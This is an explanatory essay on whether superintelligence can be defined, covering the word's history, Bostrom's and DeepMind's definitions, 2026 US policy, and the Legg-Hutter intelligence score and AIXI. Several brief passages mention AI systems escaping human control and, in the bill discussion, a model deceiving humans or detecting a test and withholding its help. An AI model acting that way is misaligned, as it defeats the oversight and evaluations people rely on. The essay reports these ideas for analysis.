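# Superintelligence: whether it can be defined, and what a mind made of mathematics and logic could do

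## What does the word "superintelligence" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of any human. The word can also refer to a mind that has it. Most people who write about superintelligence mean a future artificial intelligence (AI) system, although the usual definitions would also cover an enhanced human brain or a network of computers. Several of the largest technology companies now name superintelligence as their goal, and some researchers who study the risks of AI think that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would probably kill everyone. It therefore matters whether the word has a definite meaning and what such a mind could do.

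### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

The word is much older than the computer. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced its earliest use in the Oxford English Dictionary to 1822, when the phrase "divine superintelligence" referred to God. By about 1876 it could simply mean unusual intellectual power. Merriam-Webster's *Superintelligence* entry also dates the word to about 1822. Some press reports credit it to the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann; Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* attributes its first use to him in the early 1950s. The dictionaries rule that out, and the story probably confuses "superintelligence" with "singularity". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes a colleague's recollection that von Neumann spoke of technological progress "approaching some essential singularity in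 the history of the race". Vinge adds that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

The idea of a machine that thinks better than its makers goes back to the 1950s. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former colleague of Turing's, suggested how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design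 a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, though he allowed that machine intelligence might reach a limit.

Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the name "ultraintelligent machine" to a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings often omit.

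Good's term did not last, and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the older word instead. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's examples of these fields are social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no single person can. Bostrom said that neither is an intellect and that both do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, the scientific community can't hold a real-time conversation.

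In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the word familiar, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Later writers mostly quote this version. It compares the intellect with humans in general instead of the best human brains, and it replaces being smart with performing well, which an observer can at least try to measure. It also replaces the list of fields with "domains of interest", but doesn't specify whose interest counts. Neither version quantifies "much" or "greatly", and anyone testing a particular machine would have to choose the threshold and the list of domains.

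### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 definition sets a level of performance and leaves open how a mind might reach it. Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but faster. Bostrom (1998) had already given the standard example in *FAQ*, a set of answers he posted to a mailing list. In it, a human mind is copied onto a computer that runs it a thousand times faster than the brain does. The copy would have a thousand thoughts in the time the original took to have one, and the outside world would seem to it a thousand times slower.

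A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. An example would be a million copies of one competent AI system that divided a research programme among themselves. This form suits work that can be divided into parts, but adding members helps little with work that can't. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The collective form also seems to conflict with the 1998 paper, in which Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community. The two could be reconciled if existing organisations fall short because they do badly in too many fields, and a collective that beat people in nearly every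 field, including conversation, would qualify. But this would mean dropping the earlier objection that an organisation is not an intellect at all.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice. The usual illustration is a dog. Bostrom wrote that no amount of extra speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and some people think a strong superintelligence would stand in the same relation to us. Five years earlier, Vinge had distinguished a "weak superhumanity" that is merely fast from a "strong superhumanity" that is more than that, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like. Whether such a mind is possible remains in dispute. A quality superintelligence also might not meet the general definition of superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. According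 to *Superintelligence 5*, it need not be better or faster than people at the things they already do. A mind with one wholly new ability and ordinary skill at everything else would then count.

Bostrom thinks the choice of form matters less than it seems to, because each form could eventually build the others. The forms differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks that each can do as it stands, but have the same indirect reach. He is confident that machines can far outdo biological minds because of their advantages in hardware and software. *Superintelligence 5* lists components about ten million times faster than neurons, communication between them about two million times faster, no skull to limit their number, and software that anyone can copy or edit. These advantages are good grounds for expecting machines to gain in speed and in numbers, but they support a gain in quality much less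 directly.

### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing except play chess. It is a narrow superhuman system, one that surpasses all people in a single domain but lacks general ability. The computers of the 1950s were also narrow superhuman systems, since they outdid everyone at arithmetic but were poor at chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would need AGI's breadth and, in almost every field, the kind of clear lead over people that a chess engine has in chess.

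Business Today arranges these as a ladder that runs from narrow AI through increasingly general AI and human-level intelligence to superintelligence, though it says the ladder is not a standard technical benchmark. A real system may not fit on any single rung, because it might surpass every mathematician, translate about as well as a professional, and fail at something most children can do. Merriam-Webster's definition of *superintelligence* covers anything that surpasses humans "in overall intelligence or in some particular measure of intelligence". The second half of that definition already includes the chess engine, which neither of Bostrom's definitions does.

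### Company goals, labels and "overwhelming superintelligence"

Technology companies now use the word for a goal, often with an adjective in front. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in January 2026 that he looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world", by which he means AI that helps each user pursue their own aims. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, speaks of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and serve people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years), which prompted Nerlich to look into the word's history. The adjectives indicate whom the system should serve, but they don't clarify how much better than a person it must be,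 or at what.

The word is also used in a third way, as a label for systems that already exist. This use gained official backing when a US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Elon Musk announced that SpaceX's AI unit would change its name from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, objected to the change and compared it to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Russell considers superintelligence an aspiration and not yet a reality, because AI systems are not superhuman in all the dimensions that matter. He thinks the label would lose its meaning if it caught on. It would certainly lose the meaning Bostrom gave it, because a name for the whole field also covers chess engines and spam filters.

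Some writers on AI risk have responded to this drift by giving up the plain word. They propose "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. One reason is that most of the systems people will want to discuss in the next few years are somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, and people will call them superintelligent regardless of what philosophers prefer. A clumsy phrase that nobody uses in casual talk is more likely to keep its meaning. The other reason is that an AI moderately smarter than any individual might still lose a contest with humanity, and careful people might keep it under control. These writers fear an AI that humanity could neither defeat nor control.

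Critics of the proposal see no need to retreat, since Bostrom's definition was clear enough for the purpose and existing systems plainly fail it. A sharper criticism is that "overwhelming" does not describe a mind at all. Whether an AI could overwhelm us depends on its intelligence and also on our defences, so in a badly prepared world a fairly modest intellect might be enough. I think of that as the more useful complaint to

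 keep in view, because it separates how intelligent a mind is from what that mind could bring about.

### Computation and proof

An AI system is a program that runs on a computer, so we need a few ideas from mathematical logic to consider what an artificial mind could bring about.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a machine can follow without using judgement. An old example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then do the same with the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6, the last remainder before zero.

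Turing made the notion of an algorithm exact in 1936 with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given internal state and symbol under the head, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. A machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes using just two rules: if the head is over a stroke, move right, and if it is over a blank, write a stroke and stop. Given enough time, a Turing machine can carry out any program that a modern computer can. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because the everyday idea of a step-by-step procedure is not a mathematical one, but the rival definitions that logicians worked out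 in the 1930s all cover the same procedures.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine can take any case of it, give the right answer and stop. The definition sets no time limit, so a problem can be computable even if solving it would take longer than the Sun will last. Turing proved that some precisely stated problems are not computable.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an exact language, where each statement is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. An algorithm can check such a proof, and software that does this, such as Lean, is called a proof assistant. Finding a proof is usually much harder, because it requires searching among a vast number of possible lines. Computers found some short proofs early on. Good describes a program's proof that a triangle with two equal sides, OA and OB, has equal angles at its base.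 Schoolbooks often prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle. The program instead compared the triangle AOB with itself read backwards, as BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the two triangles match, including their base angles. Good counted this among the machine proofs that were better than the programmers would have thought of, although Pappus of Alexandria had given the same argument some sixteen centuries earlier. The proof holds for every triangle that meets its assumptions, but someone has to measure a particular field or roof truss to find out whether it meets them.

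The first question is whether anyone can turn "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" into a standard that a given mind either meets or fails, or whether it means little more than "better than people". The second is what a superintelligence could do by computation alone, and in particular how much power over the world it could gain from reasoning and existing data before it had to wait for a measurement, a material or somebody's consent.

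## Can superintelligence be defined by comparison with people?

Anyone who tests a machine against Bostrom's definition has to choose a threshold, a list of domains, which people to compare the machine with, and what tools those people may use. Several later definitions settle some of these choices, but differently enough that a system could meet one definition and fail another.

### Whom must it beat, and at what?

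*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale with five levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) describes scales of this type as a grid, with breadth (how many domains a system covers) on one side and depth (how well it does in them compared with people) on the other. A chess engine has great depth and almost no breadth, so it can't reach the general levels however well it plays. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the "Competent AGI" level requires roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and the final level requires a system to outperform individual experts. An AI that beat every chemist at chemistry and every lawyer at law would therefore reach the top level, even if a well-run laboratory of fifty chemists could still beat it.

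In October 2025 a group including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement against building superintelligence, which they described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), in a draft bill on AI data centres, quoted their demand for a prohibition that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and strong public support. If "all humans" means each person taken separately, the standard is close to the top of Morris's scale. If it means humanity working together, the standard is far higher and resembles the "overwhelming superintelligence" that some writers on risk prefer to discuss. A petition can leave this open, but lawmakers banning such systems would have to choose a reading, because the same AI might be illegal on one and permitted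 on the other.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using people as the standard. They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks, and that we overlook this because of our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that play far better than he does are not particularly hard to write, so on their view he is good at chess only in comparison with other people. If they are right, a machine's large lead over people in some domain may be due more to people's weakness there than to the machine's power.

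Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected the claim that human intelligence is specialised. They said that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because Musk and Hassabis assume unlimited resources, which no person has.

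As a replacement, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do and can also acquire useful skills that people lack. Suppose a system knows nothing about tax law today but could outdo every tax lawyer after a week of study. This definition would count tax law among the system's strengths immediately, whereas a definition based on present performance would count it only after that week.

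Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition must describe something feasible, be internally consistent, and allow people to measure progress. They reject definitions based on performance partly because a tester would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks, and they recommend measuring how fast a system learns new tasks. Their own definition still has part of this problem, because timing a system as it learns fifty tasks won't establish that it can learn *anything important*, and somebody still has to decide what is important.

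### Google DeepMind's threshold

The most demanding and specific definition comes from Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. They use "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI" on Morris's scale, and "ASI", short for artificial general superintelligence, to mean a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

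The definition so far is close to Bostrom's, but it compares the system with organisations instead of individuals. An ASI has to exceed the best result that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve. The group may get that result through teamwork or through its single best member, which matters because some work doesn't improve with more people (ten thousand novelists would probably write a worse novel together than the best of them would alone). One reason for such a high standard is that it avoids having to separate individuals from collectives. An ASI might itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel, in which case outperforming one person would prove little.

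In this definition, the comparison group is tens of thousands of expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. The group is meant to be comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably do better than this group on virtually every kind of task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 30,000 members, it would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have about one year to produce something better.

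The definition includes a date because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers far faster than a person working on paper, but only about as fast as a person using a calculator. Genewein and colleagues argue that if people may use any tool they can invent, they could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. No machine could then count as superintelligent, because each new machine would raise the human score along with its own. The year 2010 falls before the rapid progress in deep learning that began around 2012, and Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting from that year could not first build an ASI.

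But the group might build something narrower. DeepMind was a new company in 2010, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. If the imaginary experts may build such programs too, an ASI has to outplay a program like AlphaGo, and the standard is highest in fields that engineers could have automated. The standard is lower if the experts may use only tools that existed in 2010. The wording allows both readings, although there would be little reason to forbid the group from building an ASI first if it couldn't build new tools at all.

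The authors considered another definition, called "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Chess engines probably come close to this within chess, where a grandmaster who overruled the engine would usually make its play worse. The authors rejected this definition for two reasons. First, it is stricter, possibly much stricter, than requiring an AI to outperform every unaided human group, because people with good AI tools might still add something useful long after the AI had done that. Second, the word "obsolescence" wrongly suggests that people would have no role. Even if they could no longer contribute any thinking, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

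Both reasons for rejecting the test are fair, but it has a practical advantage that the paper doesn't mention. A laboratory could run it on any chosen task by comparing the system alone with the same system plus a team of experts. The alternative is impossible to run because it would require assembling thirty thousand experts, taking away everything invented since 2010, and waiting ten years.

### Four test cases

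The table applies these definitions to a pocket calculator, a chess engine, a large corporation and a late-2026 frontier model (one of the most capable general AI systems at that time).

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | Large corporation | Frontier model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | No, arithmetic only | No, chess only | No, if his earlier exclusion of companies still holds | No, its lead does not extend to virtually all domains |
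| Morris and colleagues, final level | No | No, great depth but no breadth | No, the scale grades AI systems | No |
| October 2025 statement | No | No | No, it concerns AI | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No, it cannot learn | No, it cannot learn other work | Perhaps, if an organisation counts as one intelligence | Not shown |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No, it is roughly what an ASI must beat | No, not yet general enough |

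All five definitions exclude the calculator and the chess engine, so the common complaint that "better than people" would include any useful machine doesn't apply to them. A corporation is an awkward case because it can learn almost any important skill by hiring people and fill gaps in human skill by buying equipment, such as sonar for finding objects in dark water. It therefore fits the definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence better than any machine now does, though the definition's inventors surely didn't intend this.

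The frontier model falls short mainly on breadth. Genewein and colleagues say that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. One recent feat they list is an AI translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That might have taken a sizeable team of programmers months, so on such a task it is not absurd to compare the model with an organisation. The same model may still do badly at work that an ordinary office employee finds easy.

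### Do moving baselines and vague words make the idea empty?

Fixing the date of comparison stops the human baseline from moving, but a machine could then qualify as an ASI without having any advantage over the people around it. By 2035, for example, a research team with good AI tools might outperform the experts of 2010 at nearly everything, and so might match a machine that only just met the 2010 standard. Tracking the growth of machine intelligence over decades requires a fixed baseline, much as comparing prices over decades requires correcting for inflation. But anyone who wants to know whether an AI could defeat humanity has to compare it with the people of its own time, equipped with all their tools, including other AI systems. The objection therefore applies only to definitions that use one baseline for both purposes.

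Another complaint is that "virtually all domains" is too vague to test. Chojecki shows one way to make it exact, which is to sort the test tasks into families and set a pass mark for each. A system covers a family if its average score there reaches the mark, and its raw generality score is the fraction of families it covers. "Virtually all" could then mean a raw score of at least 0.95, for example.

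The result depends on how the tester sorts the tasks, though. A system that covers nine families out of ten and fails only at managing people scores 0.9. If a different tester splits management into hiring, motivating, negotiating, settling disputes and dismissing staff, and the system fails at all five, the score falls to 9/14, or about 0.64, although the system hasn't changed. Chojecki's scale lets a tester give the families unequal weights, which could correct for this, but then the tester has to justify the weights.

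Genewein and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness differently. They take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. Intelligence is a continuum on such a measure, and they think ASI need only lie far above AGI on it, without an exact threshold for either. This is adequate for their purpose of discussing how AI might get from AGI to ASI. It is less helpful for classifying a particular system, because they don't use the score literally and they accept that real systems may have uneven abilities.

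A word can be meaningful without a sharp threshold, though some people conclude otherwise. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, yet many men are clearly bald or clearly not. Similarly, the calculator is clearly not a superintelligence, while a system that beat the 2010 experts on every task anyone set would be one, and no definition in the table would give a sensible reason to exclude it. The borderline region between them is a worry mainly because it is so large. AI systems could spend years ahead of every expert in most fields and behind a competent teenager in a few. People would then disagree about the systems they most needed to classify. They would learn more from a description of what a system did, how far ahead it was and what tools its human rivals had than from arguing over the label.

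### Executive Order 14434

Lawmakers can't leave the borderline open so easily, because a court has to decide whether a law covers a given system. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) avoids the problem by dropping the comparison with people. In the order, "Super Intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" already means in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

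A frontier model fits this description, and so does a chess engine, because it decides on moves. A pocket calculator probably doesn't, because a sum is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A corporation doesn't either, because it is not a machine. An official could classify most products by reading their specifications. Their ability would not matter, because even a program that plays chess badly is a "Super Intelligence" under the order.

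This may change. The order's opening section describes frontier systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects those capabilities. No definition seems to have become public by the deadline of 28 November 2026, though the adviser may have delivered one privately. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute.

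The new name may spread beyond government. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) adds that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

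Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, and they have publicly defined it in two different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, which Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Under either version, a system can also qualify by its power to do harm, which the press release describes as having sufficient capabilities "to destroy or disempower humanity".

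A system that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks would be about what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, and some frontier models arguably do this already. A ban using the summary's wording might therefore cover existing products. The press release's wording is narrower, but it has no equivalent of "greatly" or "virtually all", so an AI that did slightly better than people in 51 per cent of domains would fit it. The press release also doesn't specify whether "human" performance means an average adult's or the best expert's. If it means an average adult's, the ban would cover systems well below Bostrom's standard.

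The penalties make these gaps more serious. Both documents provide for up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises an earlier bill, from 2025, that would have required only that a government programme assess systems that combined long periods of autonomous operation, human-level or better cognition across most domains, and the potential to modify themselves to escape human control. A definition that requires several conditions together covers fewer systems than one that requires any of them, and an error matters less if it leads to an assessment instead of prison.

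### What could a regulator test?

A regulator could test the first part of the Sanders-Casar definition once it had made the choices that the definition leaves open. It would publish a list of domains, choose sample tasks from each, and recruit people with a stated level of skill. It would give the people and the AI the same time and tools, then count the domains in which the AI did better. Developers would know the limit in advance, although they would certainly argue about the list. The regulator could test for the top of Morris's scale in much the same way, with leading experts as the human sample. The one-page summary's phrase about easy modification would add work, because the testers would also have to try easy changes, such as connecting the model to new software or giving it a little extra training.

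The agency would have to test for superhuman adaptable intelligence differently, by inventing new tasks and measuring how much time and practice the system needs to overtake people. The tasks have to be new because a system that had seen them in training would appear to learn very quickly.

The DeepMind threshold can't be tested directly, since its human group is imaginary. As a rough substitute, a regulator could choose a problem that a large research field worked on from 2010 to 2020 without solving, and test whether an AI could solve it within a year. But real fields are never as well coordinated as the imaginary group, and most domains have no suitable historical record. Success on a few problems also wouldn't show that the AI meets the threshold on "virtually all tasks".

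A regulator could not safely test the bill's alternative condition by observing whether a system destroys humanity, so in practice it would have to look for warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The alternative condition concerns power rather than general intelligence. An AI that could design a sufficiently deadly virus might satisfy it while being useless at law, mathematics and conversation. That AI would be an "Artificial Superintelligence" under the bill but under none of the definitions in the table.

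Testers can look for all of these under controlled conditions, but a test for deception needs a careful definition, because a poker program that bluffs deceives its human opponents and few people would want to ban it. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. If a model helps a tester with a step in making a weapon, it has the ability to do so. If it doesn't help, it may lack the ability, the tester may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have detected the test and withheld its help.

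## Can superintelligence be defined without reference to people?

All the definitions tested so far compare a machine with people, so somebody has to decide which people, in which year and with which tools. A definition of intelligence that applied to any human, animal or machine would avoid those decisions. Superintelligence would then be a high range on a general scale, with people at one point below it.

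In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known scale of this kind. They reviewed a long list of definitions by psychologists, concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that sentence into a formula.

### The Legg-Hutter score

In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins are the environment, and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right in half the rounds,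 whereas "none" and "two" are each right in a quarter. A cleverer player would also keep track of the results in case the coins were biased.

An agent's success in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total can't exceed 1, so that an endless game can't outweigh all the others. They then combine the results from infinitely many environments into a single score. The environments can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter chose to give simple ones more weight than complex ones.

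Their reason was Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. The data don't rule out 58, but testers mark it wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Legg and Hutter wanted their score to reward agents that prefer simple rules.

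They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A string recording a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the string could reproduce it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes how it responds to the agent.

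Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K). This is also the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for every bit. The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, K(μ) is its complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in it. The sum covers every computable environment that respects the limit on total reward.

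Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue would score almost nothing at anything else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The measure therefore separates general from narrow ability without mentioning people. They don't know how people would score, but they suggest that, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

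### AIXI

AIXI is the imaginary agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, and its initial belief in each one equals that environment's weight. After each observation, it raises its belief in the environments that made the observation likely and lowers its belief in the others. To choose an action, it considers every possible future, including its own later choices and all the responses they might get, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that this makes AIXI explore without being told to. It tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward, and stops when it knows enough. Because the score is a weighted average over all environments, an agent designed for one environment can still do better than AIXI there.

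Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. The second program, with the first one inside it, might be only a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program of under a million bits can print that string. (If the first program were enormous, a number larger than a million would lead to the same contradiction.) Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but no general method can establish that a shorter program doesn't exist.

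Even with a complete table of complexities, AIXI would be impractical because it would still have to examine every possible future. Programmers can write algorithms that approach AIXI from below as they get more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily.

In principle, a computable agent can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this with a lookup table that lists AIXI's moves for the first k turns, though somebody would need AIXI to fill in the table. Their version of the score gives later rewards less weight, so if k is large enough, the agent's later moves hardly affect its score. Legg and Hutter would accept such a table as highly intelligent, because they judge an agent only by how well it performs.

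### Changing the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a particular universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, serves as the programming language. Changing the reference machine can change how the same agents rank, as a toy example shows.

Suppose only two environments exist, both two-turn games in which the agent presses a red or green button each turn. In Repeat, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its two presses match, and in Switch, it gets a reward of 1 if they differ. Agent A presses red twice, so it succeeds only in Repeat. Agent B presses red and then green, so it succeeds only in Switch.

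The first reference machine has a short command for "is the same as" but needs several commands to express "is different from". On this machine, Repeat has a complexity of 2 bits and Switch 5 bits. Real programs would be longer, but only the difference of 3 bits affects the ranking. A second machine has the short command for "is different from" instead, which swaps the two complexities.

| Reference machine | Weight of Repeat | Weight of Switch | Score of A | Score of B |
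|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2^(−2) = 0.25 | 2^(−5) = 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.03125 |
| Second | 2^(−5) = 0.03125 | 2^(−2) = 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.25 |

Agent A scores eight times as high as agent B on the first machine and an eighth as high on the second, although neither agent has changed. Neither machine is obviously the natural one.

The choice of machine usually matters little for Kolmogorov complexity alone. A translator program lets one machine run programs written for another, so an object's complexity can't change by more than the translator's length. A 500-bit translator makes little difference to a file with a complexity of a million bits. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, complexity is an exponent, so 500 extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 2^500.

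Leike and Hutter showed how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Given an AIXI based on one reference machine, one can choose a second that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment where the AIXI's first move leads to no reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. On the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a near-maximum score. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

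A bad reference machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour, because it determines AIXI's initial beliefs. Suppose AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that its world will behave normally as long as AIXI obeys some arbitrary rule, but will never give it any reward again once it breaks the rule. While AIXI obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary world, so it never becomes less sure. It believes that breaking the rule has only a 1 per cent chance of bringing any reward, which makes the expected reward at most 0.01. If it expects 0.3 from obeying, it will obey. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI in this position whose task is to predict binary digits. Its rule gets only every third digit right, so it would do worse than an agent that guessed by tossing a coin.

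### Can anyone choose a reference machine fairly?

Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and they suggested limiting its size. Their expectation is plausible for everyday programming languages, which are not designed to manipulate intelligence rankings, but nobody has found a principled definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt, in which universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely. The goal was to find a stable long-run share for each machine, but no stable shares exist.

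Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This restriction might not exclude rigged machines either. By Leike and Hutter's formula, a machine rigged to make AIXI follow a rule whenever AIXI expects more than 0.01 in reward from obeying needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translation in the other direction takes more bits, but the number depends partly on the length of the rule, and "do nothing" is a short rule.

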